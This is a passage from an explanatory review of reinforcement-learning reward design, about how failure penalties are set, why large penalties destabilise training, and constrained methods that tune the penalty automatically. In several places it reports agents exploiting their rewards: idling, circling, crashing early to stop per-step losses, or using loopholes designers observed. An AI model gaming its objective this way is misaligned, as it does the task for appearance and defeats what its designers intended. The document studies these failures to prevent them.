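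The rule ignores C, but Nangue Tasse expects the penalty to compensate by growing on its own. Once the critic has learned from a reward of −25, it may give some risky states a value close to −25, and the next penalty could be around −45. An agent in a highly random environment fails more often, which should make its penalty larger still. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the penalty will stop growing at the right level.

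Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present the rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* as an algorithm that works with any reinforcement learning method and adds no settings to tune. They do not claim in the abstract to have found an exact threshold, which is consistent with the problems with the theorem.

### How the rule performed

The thesis first tests the rule on Lava Gridworld, a grid of 11 positions where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent gets +1 at the goal and −0.1 for each step. When its moves always work, D is 9 and C is 1, so the formula gives a failure penalty of −9.9. The agent learned a penalty of only −1.1, its lowest task reward minus its highest, which was enough for it to take the short path beside the lava without falling in.

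The program then replaced the agent's move with a random one in 25% or 50% of steps. The agent learned a larger penalty and took a longer path around the other side of a wall. It still failed more often as the randomness increased, because it started next to the lava and a random move could push it in immediately, which no penalty could have prevented.

Harder tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. The robots sense the distance to nearby objects and control their movement continuously, and training uses discounting, so the theorem's assumptions don't hold. Nangue Tasse added the rule to TRPO, a standard training algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. In a task called Pillar, a robot had to drive around a large pillar to reach a goal. The robot learned to stay farther from the pillar as the noise in its movements increased.

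The 2023 experiments compared four methods on PointGoal1-Hard, where a robot collects reward by reaching a series of goals and an episode ends if it touches a hazard. The methods were plain TRPO, TRPO with the learned penalty, and TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which try to keep a separate measure of failure within a limit, set to zero for this test. The three methods without the learned penalty achieved high returns but had relatively high failure rates. They took risky routes that earned reward quickly and often ended in a collision. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered the return.

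In the thesis's version of these tasks, a collision earns −1, so plain TRPO also had a failure penalty, but a small one, which may partly explain its poor safety record. The comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO is more informative, because those methods are designed to keep failures within a limit. The thesis also tests robots that push a box or press buttons among moving obstacles, and Nangue Tasse reports that agents with the learned penalty were consistently safer than those trained with earlier methods.

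The "Hard" tasks are all modified so that touching a hazard ends the episode. In the original PointGoal1, the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, so it can receive the penalty many times in one episode. The rule still led to fewer unsafe steps there than the other methods, but the robot struggled to collect reward while avoiding the hazards. The theory covers only failures that end an episode, and this result suggests that the restriction matters in practice.

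The rule also treats every failure as equally bad. The 2023 version of the work acknowledges that this makes the agent very cautious and that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. It suggests multiplying the penalty by a weight for each kind of failure, but a designer would then have to choose the weights.

Minimising the failure rate can also mean not doing the task. In Pillar, the robot prioritised avoiding collisions once its movements were too noisy for it to reach the goal safely. Nangue Tasse counts this as the correct result, and for some robots it would be. But if the car in the trip example can end an episode by staying parked, its lowest possible crash rate is zero. A penalty large enough to enforce that rate will keep the car parked even if it would crash only once in a million trips. A designer who wants the car to drive has to decide how much risk is acceptable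 and set the penalty from the indifference point instead.

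## Why do large penalties destabilise training or stop the agent from acting?

A penalty set from the indifference point ranks the possible policies correctly, but the agent still has to find the best one by trial and error, and a large penalty can make that search fail. This can happen for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

### Rare crashes and noisy averages

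Training algorithms typically collect a batch of episodes, look at the returns and then adjust the policy. Suppose the car in the trip example, which earns 10 points per completed trip, faces a penalty of 1,000,000 and crashes on one trip in 1,000. On average it scores about −990 points per trip. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual trips stray from that average, is

(10 + 1,000,000) × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 31,600 points.

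In a batch of 100 trips, the chance of no crash is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A batch with no crash averages 10 points, while a batch with one crash averages about −9,990. No batch of this size can come close to the true average, so the algorithm usually uses an estimate that is far too high, and occasionally one that is ten times too negative.

The noise grows with the penalty:

| Crash penalty | Standard deviation of one trip | Trips needed to measure the average to within about 1 point |
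|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 1 billion |

Suppose the car starts driving in a way that earns 1 extra point per trip. The improvement soon shows up in the averages if the crash penalty is 100, but the noise from the crashes hides it if the penalty is 1,000,000.

A larger penalty doesn't make it easier to tell which driving policy is safer. It widens the gap in return between a safe policy and a dangerous one, but multiplies the noise by the same factor. Measuring a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% takes about 100,000 trips, whatever the size of the penalty.

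This noise affects the policy directly. Many algorithms make an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to a lower one. If the critic correctly predicts −990 points, every completed trip counts as 1,000 points better than predicted, even if the car cut a corner. After a rare crash, the algorithm discourages every action on that trip about 1,000 times as strongly as it encourages the actions on a completed trip. These updates average out correctly over very many batches, but any single one may make the policy worse.

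Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019) note in *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* that the simplest algorithms of this kind need too many samples, and that an update may not improve the policy unless it is tiny. TRPO and PPO limit the size of each update, which prevents the worst swings but can't supply the crashes that are missing from a batch. These limits may also reduce the influence of crashes relative to safe trips, because they shrink the rare large updates after crashes and leave the many small updates after safe trips unchanged.

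### A cliff in the critic's estimates

The critic has to represent a sudden drop in value. When the car is driving towards a wall and can still brake in time, its expected return is close to 10 points. A metre later, when it can't, the expected return is −1,000,000. A neural network's output tends to change gradually as its input changes, so the critic also gives some of the nearby safe states values that are far too low. If the estimate for a safe state is wrong by 1% of the drop, the error is 10,000 points, a thousand times what a trip earns. The car may then avoid safe roads because they run close to walls. With a penalty of 100, the same relative error is about 1 point.

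Crashes also disturb what the critic has already learned. The critic usually learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and the return that followed, which makes each correction proportional to the error. An unexpected crash produces a correction about 100,000 times larger than an ordinary error of 10 points does. Because the same network weights produce the estimates for every state, this correction also shifts estimates for states unrelated to the crash. Many critics learn partly from their own estimate of the next state, so the new errors spread to earlier states.

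Training programs often cap the total size of a correction. This stops the network from changing too much at once, but it doesn't change each error's share of the correction. If a batch contains one error of 1,000,000 from a crash and 99 errors of 10, the crash makes up 99.9% of the total with or without the cap.

Another remedy is to rescale the returns. If the program divides them by 31,600, a crash subtracts about 32 points and a trip adds 0.0003. A critic trained on the old scale would give wrong estimates on the new one. Pop-Art, a method that Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, solves this by adjusting the network's last layer whenever the scale changes, so that its estimates in the original units stay the same. Rescaling keeps the numbers in a range that the network can handle, but the penalty for a crash is still 100,000 times as large as the reward for a trip.

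Researchers still normalise returns. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) trained simulated robots with normalised returns, several critics and normalised network layers. In one task, where a robot had to move a rod through a maze of cylinders, they also clipped the reward for each step to between −1 and 2 to make training more stable. The nominal penalty for touching a cylinder was 100, but clipping protected the critic from it by keeping the reward for every step at −1 or above. Raising the nominal penalty to 1,000 would therefore have changed nothing.

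### When doing nothing scores best

Better numerical methods don't help if inaction really earns more than the agent's current attempts. As the beginner in the trip example learns that parking scores better, it drives less often. If it drives in only one episode in 1,000, it needs 1,000 times as many episodes to get the same practice. The critic's estimate of what driving earns also stays low, because it was learned when the agent drove badly and there is little new experience to correct it.

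*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) tested four penalty sizes on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The arm had to reach a target without touching a spherical obstacle. At every step it lost points equal to its distance from the target, and it gained 2 points if its hand was within 3 cm of the target. An episode lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the arm collided. Pham and colleagues trained the arm with TRPO for 15,000 episodes and averaged the results over three runs.

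An arm that kept its hand at the target for a whole episode would earn 400 points. The last column of the table uses this figure to estimate when trying to reach the target is worth the risk of colliding. The estimate leaves out the smaller distance penalty and assumes that an arm that collides earns nothing before it does.

| Reward for a collision | What the arm learned | Collision risk at which trying and staying put tie |
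|---|---|---|
| −20 | Never learned to avoid collisions | 95% |
| −100 | Total reward similar to −200, with twice as many collisions | 80% |
| −200 | Half as many collisions as with −100 | 67% |
| −1,000 | Fewer collisions, but it stayed near its starting pose | 29% |

Pham and colleagues say that with a reward of −1,000, the optimal strategy is to stay near the start. By this estimate, that is true only for an arm that would collide on more than about 29% of its attempts. A skilled arm would earn more by reaching for the target, but an arm can't develop that skill if it stays near the start.

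The experiment supports the claim that the size of a penalty needs care, but it provides less evidence about whether setting it takes an expert. Trying four values was enough to find a usable one. The task was also very simple, and each value was tested in only three runs. Pham and colleagues thought that a designer could eventually find a reward that steadily reduced collisions, but they objected that a real robot would have to collide many times while learning from it. They therefore built a layer that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

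*Trajectory First* describes a more recent example, in which a robot arm had to press a button set in a box and lost points for touching any other part of the box. Braun and colleagues raised this collision penalty significantly to imitate a badly specified reward. Their baseline was Domino, an algorithm that trains several policies at once and encourages them to differ as long as each earns a nearly optimal return. Under the higher penalty, Domino's policies stopped interacting with the button, and their final returns were near zero.

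The alternative was a warm start. A search program first tried out whole movements, each a smooth curve with a few adjustable points, to find varied ones that earned a high reward. The policies then trained on equal parts of their own experience and the best of these movements. Their return also fell under the higher penalty, but it stayed well above Domino's, and all of them pressed the button. The search's simulation steps counted towards the same total, so these policies had no more practice than Domino.

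The warm start shows that pressing the button was still worthwhile under the higher penalty, so Domino's policies were stuck on a worse solution. Normalising the returns hadn't prevented this. By contrast, staying parked is the better choice for a car that can't drive safely enough. The Domino result comes from five runs of one task, and Domino also rewards variety, so a simpler algorithm might respond differently.

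Even the standard penalty could cause inaction if the agent explored clumsily. Another baseline explored by adding random noise to the policy network's weights, which made the arm bump into the box so often that the final policies tended to leave the button alone. In the maze, most of Domino's policies took the safe routes around the obstacles. A path between the cylinders might have earned almost as much, but a policy that changes gradually from one route to another has to pass through versions that collide.

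### Making inaction cost something

A designer can discourage idling by subtracting a small amount from the reward at every step, often called a living penalty. The ships in the 2019 paper had one. Each ship had to follow a path across open water and avoid obstacles along it, and a weight λ between 0 and 1 set the importance of following the path relative to avoiding obstacles. Meyer and colleagues expected that the ship might stop in a safe place, where it would score about zero.

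Their path reward for a ship that is exactly on course and moving at a fraction v of its top speed is λ(2v + 1) per step. A ship that stopped on the path would therefore have earned λ points per step for doing nothing. Meyer and colleagues chose the living penalty so that a ship on the path with no obstacles nearby breaks even at 10% of top speed, which gives 1.2λ. The reward on the path is then

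λ(2v − 0.2),

or −0.2λ for a ship that has stopped and 1.8λ for one at full speed. A ship that stops far from the path loses the full 1.2λ at each step.

Like the parking penalty in the previous section, a living penalty makes the agent accept more risk. The parking penalty must exceed 12 points to keep the beginner in the trip example driving, and driving then has a higher expected reward than parking even if the car crashes on one trip in five. Unless the designer removes the penalty, the reward will still encourage this much risk after the car has learned to drive well.

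### Failing early to avoid further losses

If an agent loses points at every step, it can also stop the losses by failing. Suppose it can't earn anything, loses c points per step and has T steps left. Failing immediately scores better if the failure penalty is less than c × T. When the penalty is too small, the chain-walk agent from the previous section enters the unsafe state for this reason.

The same thing may have happened to the robot arm with a collision reward of −20. Some of its targets were out of reach. If the program measured distance in metres, an arm whose hand stayed 10 cm short of the target for all 200 steps lost 20 points, the same as for a collision. When the target was further out of reach, the arm lost fewer points by colliding early. The benefit of colliding probably came from ending the losses in the current episode. Pham and colleagues suggest that the arm might hit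 the obstacle to start a new episode, but the return covers only one episode.

The ships' reward has a similar weakness. A collision ends the episode with a penalty of 2,000(1 − λ) points, which is zero at λ = 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so a ship that stops far from the path and never moves again loses about 1,000 times the living penalty, or 1,200λ, plus any penalty for nearby obstacles. A ship that collides immediately loses less if λ is above 0.625.

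A ship that can still make progress along the path earns more by sailing on than by crashing, so the trained ships didn't necessarily crash on purpose. Meyer and colleagues trained one policy that received λ as an input and tested it on 100 random courses at each value of λ. The ship reached its goal on 87% of courses at λ = 1, 95% at λ = 0.1 and all of them at λ = 0.00001. Over the same range, its average distance from the path rose from 22 to 67 metres. λ changes both the reward for following the path and the penalty for a collision, so the test can't separate their effects.

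In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020) extended the method to ships in moving traffic. They warn that agents tend to exploit a reward by standing still or going in circles, and they kept a constant living penalty. The penalty for a collision is now 10,000 points regardless of the weight on the path, so there is no longer a setting where collisions go unpenalised.

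The two penalties therefore have to be set together. A higher living penalty makes failing early more attractive, so the failure penalty has to rise as well. But a higher failure penalty lowers the return that an agent early in training can expect from trying, which again gives it a reason to do nothing.

### When the reward rises but success doesn't

Training can also go wrong with a small failure penalty if the other rewards are badly balanced. In *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso*, Johnson, Alessi and colleagues (2025) trained a robot with two soft, air-driven arms to lift large boxes by hugging them. The robot gained 10 points for raising a box by half a metre and lost 2 for tipping it over, and either outcome ended the episode. One version of the reward added points for bringing the chest close to the box, for touching the box when the chest was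 near its height, and for raising the box.

With this shaped reward, the robot's total reward rose throughout training, but its success rate stopped improving after 30 million steps. The robot often grasped before it was close enough and tipped the box. Johnson and colleagues ran each version ten times, and results varied much more with this reward than with the alternative described below.

The size of the rewards may explain this. Each contact earned 0.1 points per step, at 20 steps per second. A single contact held for five seconds therefore earned as much as a successful lift, and one second of contact offset the penalty for tipping the box. The reward had no per-step penalty, so the robot gained nothing by ending an episode early. The tipping was more likely a side effect of reaching for contact too soon.

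In the alternative version, Johnson and colleagues replaced the extra terms with a single reward for staying close to a simple hand-designed lifting motion. The success rate approached 100% within 15 million steps. The final policy lifted 94.1% of 1,000 new boxes in simulation, and the real robot succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. The hand-designed motion alone had lifted 93.1% of the simulated boxes. Much of the success therefore came from starting with a method that worked, as with the warm start for the button task.

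The experiment shows that terms in the reward other than the failure penalty can make training unstable. It doesn't test the effect of a large penalty, because both versions had the same 2-point penalty for tipping. If results become erratic after a designer adds a failure penalty, the penalty may not be the cause.

### Forgetting a danger that has become rare

An agent normally has to fail at least once before a penalty can affect it, and it may later forget what it learned. Once it has learned to avoid crashing, its recent experience contains almost no crashes. It keeps updating its network for ordinary situations, which can gradually change how it acts in dangerous ones. Eventually it crashes again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid crashing.

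*Trial without Error* (2017) describes a test of this explanation. A safeguard based on human intervention blocked an agent's catastrophic actions, which let the researchers count its attempts. The agent learned to avoid most of these actions, but the rate of attempts levelled off above zero. Forgetting was a more likely cause than randomness in the agent's choice of actions, because the rate of attempts fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which stops the network from changing. In an ordinary agent that had already mastered the video game Pong, the probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30% as training continued.

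A larger penalty makes each reminder of failure stronger, but not more frequent. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) proposed warning the agent before it fails. A second model, the fear model, is trained to predict the probability that a catastrophe is about to happen, and the algorithm uses this prediction as a penalty when it updates the agent's value estimates. The agent can then be penalised for approaching a cliff edge even if it hasn't fallen off for a long time.

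This penalty can change which policy is best, because it isn't potential-based shaping. An agent might give up some reward to avoid states that are only close to danger. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can reduce average return, and show that the method tolerates some errors by the fear model. In their experiments, agents with the fear model solved small tasks on which ordinary agents kept failing, did better on several Atari games, and tended to learn faster. The designer still has to decide how large the penalty for a predicted catastrophe should be.

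*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also uses fear as an internally generated reward. The agent estimates how afraid to be from its memory of earlier interactions. The paper criticises standard methods for relying on direct visits to a state to learn its value, which is a serious drawback when the agent should never enter that state.

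## How do experts set rewards, and what goes wrong?

Designers usually guess a failure penalty, train an agent with it, watch what the agent does and adjust. They rarely seem to calculate the penalty from the risk they would accept. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, as had the designers of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues studied.

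### One round of trial and error

The designer first lists the things to reward or penalise and gives each a weight. The reward for a step is the weighted sum

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N.

For the lander, r₁ might be 1 on a crash and 0 otherwise, with w₁ = −100. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets out this formula and notes that there is no systematic procedure for tuning the weights or the terms. Designers rely on their knowledge of the task and a guess at how the agent will learn. In the survey, which allowed several answers, 15 of the 24 people had used intuition about learning, 13 had built in knowledge of how the agent should behave, and 15 had started from somebody else's reward function.

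The designer then picks an algorithm and its settings, trains an agent and judges the result. Eighteen respondents watched the trained agent, and 15 plotted some measure of performance. The return is a poor guide because changing the weights changes its scale. If the designer raises the lander's crash penalty from 100 to 300, the average return drops even if the lander crashes as often as before.

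Deciding what to change next is probably the hardest step. An agent that has stopped improving may have a badly weighted reward, an unsuitable learning rate or too little training, and these problems can look the same. When their agents levelled off at poor performance, 13 respondents changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole in the reward, and only four had seen no poor behaviour.

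Each round requires at least one training run. On the small task that Booth and colleagues used, a run took three to nine minutes on a desktop computer. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to walk in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*). Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) needed 22 to 32 hours on a data-centre graphics card to train a simulated car (*CaRL*). At one run each, 50 rounds would take about half a day for the humanoid and more than six weeks for the car.

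One run per setting may not be enough, either. Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach, an older driving agent whose reward has many terms, five times with the same settings. Its driving score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines distance covered with deductions for infractions, averaged 22, with a standard deviation of 14 between runs. A designer who trained one agent with each of two equally good penalties could easily see a 20-point gap and conclude that one penalty was better. Five runs of each would more than halve the noise, but the comparison would take about 13 days on one GPU.

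### Do good rewards stay good when the setup changes?

Designers who set rewards by trial and error test each one with whatever algorithm and settings they happen to be using. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it performs better than an alternative in the setups the designer tried but worse over a wider range of setups.

They looked for this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and in each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food, and only if it isn't thirsty. Eating keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking ends thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible.

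The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry or thirsty, so the designer sets four numbers, one for each combination. In the order "hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither", rewarding only the goal of not being hungry gives [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each number and dropped combinations that obviously reward the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each one and ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent not hungry over all of training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the reward functions again. They also compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks, but with only 107 reward functions because neural networks train more slowly.

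The last column below shows Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| What changed | Reward functions | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
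| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means that the two rankings put 53.5% of pairs in the same order, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In one of the most extreme cases, agents with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] spent about 47 steps per episode not hungry at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 6 at 0.99. Booth and colleagues confirmed this gap with 1,000 new runs at each discount factor.

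Some of the disagreement has benign causes. With only ten runs per reward function, functions with similar scores can swap ranks by chance. The discount factor also affects which policy is best, so some of these rewards may define a different task at 0.8 than at 0.99. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, so this can't explain the results for the learning rate. The scores also cover the whole of training, so a reward ranks low if it takes a long time to produce good behaviour.

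Some rewards did work well outside the setting they were chosen for. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In repeat tests, it did about as well at a discount factor of 0.5 as the reward that had originally ranked first there, and at 0.8 it did better than the original first-ranked reward. This reward is the goal, [0, 0, 1, 1], rescaled and shifted. Every episode has the same length, so the shift adds the same amount to every policy's return, and policies rank the same under both rewards. For both PPO and A2C, the best reward was [0, 0, 1, 1].

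The reward [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] also ranks every policy in this order, but its penalties are ten times as large as its positive rewards. It came third out of 5,196 at a discount factor of 0.5. At 0.99, its agents spent 9 steps per episode not hungry, compared with 49 for the best reward. So the size of a penalty can greatly affect learning even when it doesn't change which policy is best. This may be because an agent whose estimates start at zero finds every action it tries worse than expected, so it keeps switching to actions it has tried less. A penalty of 1 at every step adds up to −2 at a discount factor of 0.5 but approaches −100 at 0.99, so the estimates take much longer to settle at 0.99.

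### Thirty experts and one hour

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could in an hour, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it, and all but one were students. On average, each participant tried 4.1 reward functions. The plain reward [0, 0, 1, 1] would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, but 97% of them added other incentives.

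Sixteen of the 30 experts (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to express the task. Booth and colleagues checked this by calculating the best policy for each reward function, so poor training can't explain the failures. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The layout changed at random with each new agent, so experts who trained only a few agents may never have seen the opposite-corner layout.

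The main cause was that participants judged each state by itself, while the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. Most (83%) reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and gets 1, being both is worst and gets −1, and the other states fall in between. One participant arrived at [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] this way. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible by itself.

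The reason is that, in the hard layout of the smaller grid, drinking at every step earns 0.3 points per step with no risk, while even a lucky trip to the food earns less. The food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent stays free of thirst on the way (9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points), eats ten times (10 points) and then walks back hungry and thirsty (9 × −1 = −9 points). It earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step.

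A designer can easily make the same mistake with a failure penalty. A crash might seem ten times as bad as a completed trip is good, so the designer chooses −100 for a crash and +10 for a completed trip. As the trip example showed, driving then scores better than parking even if the car crashes on one trip in 12.

Booth and colleagues' other main result, that 68% of experts overfitted their reward functions, is weaker. The 68% is 15 of the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout. A final choice counted as overfitted if one of the same person's earlier rewards beat it by at least four steps per episode with any one of three standard algorithms. This test ignores the algorithm and settings the person had used, so it doesn't distinguish a reward that worked well only with them from one that was a poor choice even with them.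 An alternative test that averages over the three algorithms gives 11 of 24, or 46%.

### Tuning the lander by hand

In a more recent study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates set the eight weights in the lander's reward. They watched 15 pairs of videos in which an expert had picked the better flight. They could see the return that their weights gave to each flight, but they didn't train any agents. Six of them also received a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices.

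Muslimani and colleagues then trained landers with the participants' final weights. The landers touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts if the participant had seen the score, and in 20% if not. With the standard reward, landers succeed in 100% of attempts. The 20% is an average over only five people, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

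Neither study included beginners, so they don't show how much expertise helps. Each was also harder than normal work in one respect, since Booth and colleagues allowed only an hour and Muslimani and colleagues didn't let participants see a trained agent. Still, many trained practitioners in both studies ended up with rewards that didn't work, on tasks far simpler than driving. An expert who sets the penalty, as Song and Schneider advise, may therefore still choose a bad one.

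### Moving a penalty to another system

Hungry Thirsty has no failure that ends the episode, so results for failure penalties could differ. Evidence from robots and simulated cars suggests that these penalties have the same problem, though not always.

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to walk with a reward that other researchers had tuned for PPO. With PPO, the reward produced a natural walk. With their own algorithm, FastTD3, the arms jerked so abruptly that they considered the result unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties on the way the robot moved gave FastTD3 a smooth walk, but with those penalties PPO learned slowly and produced a walk too slow to be useful. They compared the walks by eye.

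Later that year, an overlapping team found a reward that carried over better. Humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune. In the work on 15-minute training, Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten, and nearly the same reward worked for two robots and three algorithms, including PPO. A fall ends the episode, so the robot loses the points it would have earned for staying upright. The other penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer, much like the schedule that Knox and colleagues proposed for crash penalties. Even with this simpler reward, the algorithms needed careful tuning.

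One of the tuned settings was the discount factor. A value of 0.97 worked better for walking, and 0.99 worked better for copying longer human movements. Switching from 0.99 to 0.97 reduces the present weight of a failure penalty 100 steps ahead from 37% to less than 5% of its full value, even though the penalty set in the code stays the same.

The number of steps that go into each update of the policy can matter just as much. When Jaeger and colleagues raised it from 256 to 1,024, the driving score of cars trained with the Roach reward fell from 34 to 2. This reward also gives points for being in the right position and facing the right way. A car can collect these points without moving, and on many routes the cars did. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer, so longer training might have given a different result.

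Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with a simpler one, and the same change then raised the score from 21 to 38. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and fewer while breaking a rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode and subtracts only 1 point, because a larger penalty could teach an untrained car not to drive at all. The main deterrent is losing the points for the rest of the route. However, a car that crashes halfway can earn up to 49 points, more than the zero a parked car earns, so this reward fails the first comparison that Knox and colleagues proposed.

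Some weights need less careful tuning. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) describes a reaction task for a simulated arm. Without a penalty for effort, any success bonus between 0.5 and 100 gave 100% accuracy, and larger bonuses only slowed training. The weight on distance to the target also hardly mattered over a thousandfold range. But too large an effort penalty made the arm fail the task, so the penalty needed more careful tuning than the rewards for success.

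A reward with fewer terms needs less tuning, but it leaves out things that people want. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained one driving policy with a reward that covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. They report that this reward needs almost no tuning but ignores comfort and keeping to the lane. They trained a second policy with a more complex reward that has ten weights, which they drew at random for each car in each episode and gave to the policy as an input. After this single training run, they could make the cars drive aggressively, normally or cautiously by changing the weights. Somebody still has to choose the range of weights before training and the values to use afterwards.

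## Can the penalty be tuned automatically?

Constrained reinforcement learning, the most established way to automate the tuning, lets a designer state how often failure is acceptable and has the training program work out the penalty. Someone who knows nothing about reinforcement learning may be able to set that limit, without having to decide how many points to deduct for each crash.

### From a limit to a penalty

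The program records failures separately from the reward, as a cost. For the lander, the cost is 1 if an episode ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the crash rate. Write J_R for the average return of a policy, J_C for its average cost and d for the limit. The task is then to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

Ordinary training algorithms can't handle the condition directly, so the program folds it into a single objective, the Lagrangian, using a number λ that is never negative:

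L = J_R − λ(J_C − d).

The agent maximises L, while the program chooses the λ that minimises it. If the policy crashes more often than the limit allows, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so such a policy can't be the solution. If the policy stays below the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, and only the return counts.

For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent maximises J_R − λJ_C, which is an ordinary return with λ points deducted for each crash. The multiplier λ is therefore a failure penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price for breaking the constraint.

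The program adjusts this price in small steps. The slope of L with respect to λ is d − J_C, and a step of size η downhill gives

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

In the lander example, the late burn crashes in 5% of episodes and scores worse than the slow descent once the crash penalty exceeds 200 points. Suppose the limit is 2%, η is 1,000 and λ starts at 0, with no other crash penalty. The first update raises λ to 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 30. After seven updates λ reaches 210, and the slow descent becomes the better policy without anyone having to calculate the threshold.

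### Overshoot and oscillation

The slow descent never crashes, so the next update lowers λ by 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 points to 190, which makes the late burn the better policy again. An agent that always found the best policy immediately would keep switching between the two.

A neural network changes more gradually, but λ still overshoots. It rises while the crash rate is above the limit, so it peaks when the rate falls back to the limit. By then the penalty is higher than it needs to be, and the agent becomes too cautious. λ then falls until the agent is crashing too often again.

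Solving for the best λ exactly at each step would make this worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best λ jumps from zero to the highest value allowed as soon as the cost crosses the limit, even when the cost is known exactly.

One early remedy was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. Before each update, CPO predicts how the new policy will change the cost, and it shrinks or redirects an update that would break the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), CPO keeps every policy within the limit up to a bounded error, but it needs a reliable estimate of the cost. In the comparison OpenAI published with its Safety Gym tasks in 2019, the simpler methods that adjust λ did as well as CPO or better.

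Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, therefore kept the simple method and changed how λ responds. They had seen overshoot or oscillation in most Safety Gym tasks. In the language of control engineering, the standard update is an integral controller, because it adds up past errors. They added two more terms, as in the PID controllers that regulate temperature or speed in many machines:

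λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The excess is J_C − d, and the last term is zero if the cost has fallen. The next table shows λ with and without the K_P term for a series of invented crash rates. The limit is 2%, K_I is 1,000, K_P is 2,000, and earlier updates have built up 100 points.

| Crash rate | λ from the sum alone | λ with the K_P term |
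|---|---|---|
| 5% | 130 | 190 |
| 4% | 150 | 190 |
| 3% | 160 | 180 |
| 2% | 160 | 160 |
| 1% | 150 | 130 |
| 0.5% | 135 | 105 |

With the extra term, λ is high while the agent is crashing often and is already falling by the time the crash rate drops to the limit. The K_D term reacts even earlier. If the crash rate climbs from 0.5% to 1.5%, still within the limit, a K_D of 2,000 adds 20 points to λ.

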